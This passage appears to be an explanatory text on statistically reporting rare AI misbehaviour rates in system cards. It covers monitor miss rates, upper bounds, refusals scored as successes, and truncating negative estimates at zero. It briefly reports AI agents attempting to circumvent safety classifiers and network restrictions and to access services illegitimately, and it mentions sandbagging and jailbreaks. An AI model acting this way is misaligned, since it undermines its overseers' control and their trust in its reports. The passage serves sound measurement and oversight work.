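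### Publishing a rate of zero

System cards often give an upper limit on the rate of rare misbehaviour or say that monitoring found none. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Monitoring found no sandbagging. Anthropic uses similar wording for the later Mythos 5.1.

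"Fewer than 0.01%" is more informative than zero, but readers need to know what a completion is and how many violations the monitor misses. If an agent's task takes 100 completions, a rate of one incident in 10,000 completions could mean one in 100 tasks. If the monitor catches only half of the incidents, the true rate is twice the reported one. Readers also need the number of completions to turn "no instances" into an upper limit with the 3/n rule.

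OpenAI gives 95% intervals for how often Astra refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. It warns that scores on deliberately difficult prompts don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. It later added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

Some reported figures are biased on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals as successes in some capability tests to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". This is sensible for judging whether a model could be dangerous, but it can mislead readers who compare models. For example, a model that answers every question and gets half right scores 50%, while an equally capable model that refuses 40% of the questions and gets half of the rest right scores 70%. The commentary suggests that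 the few large gains in Astra's results are probably due to this adjustment.

There are also good reasons to publish zero when the estimated rate is negative. The true rate can't be below zero, so zero is always closer to it than a negative estimate is. A published rate of −0.13% could also make readers distrust a sound method. Cutting off the part of an interval below zero, as Lee and colleagues do, is also safe because it can't remove the true rate.

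The raw estimate and the full interval should still appear beside the published figure. Without them, nobody can average or compare results properly, or see that a detector's error rates have changed. If the whole interval is below zero, cutting it off at zero leaves a range from 0 to 0, which looks like certainty. This would happen with the 60 flags in the earlier example if the developer treated the FPR as exactly 1%.

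For the week with 90 flags, a developer could publish a rate of 0% along with the raw estimate of −0.13%, the interval from −0.94% to 0.69%, and the counts used to calculate them. Readers would then know that the true rate could be as high as 6,900 violations per million transcripts and that labelling more harmless transcripts would narrow the interval.
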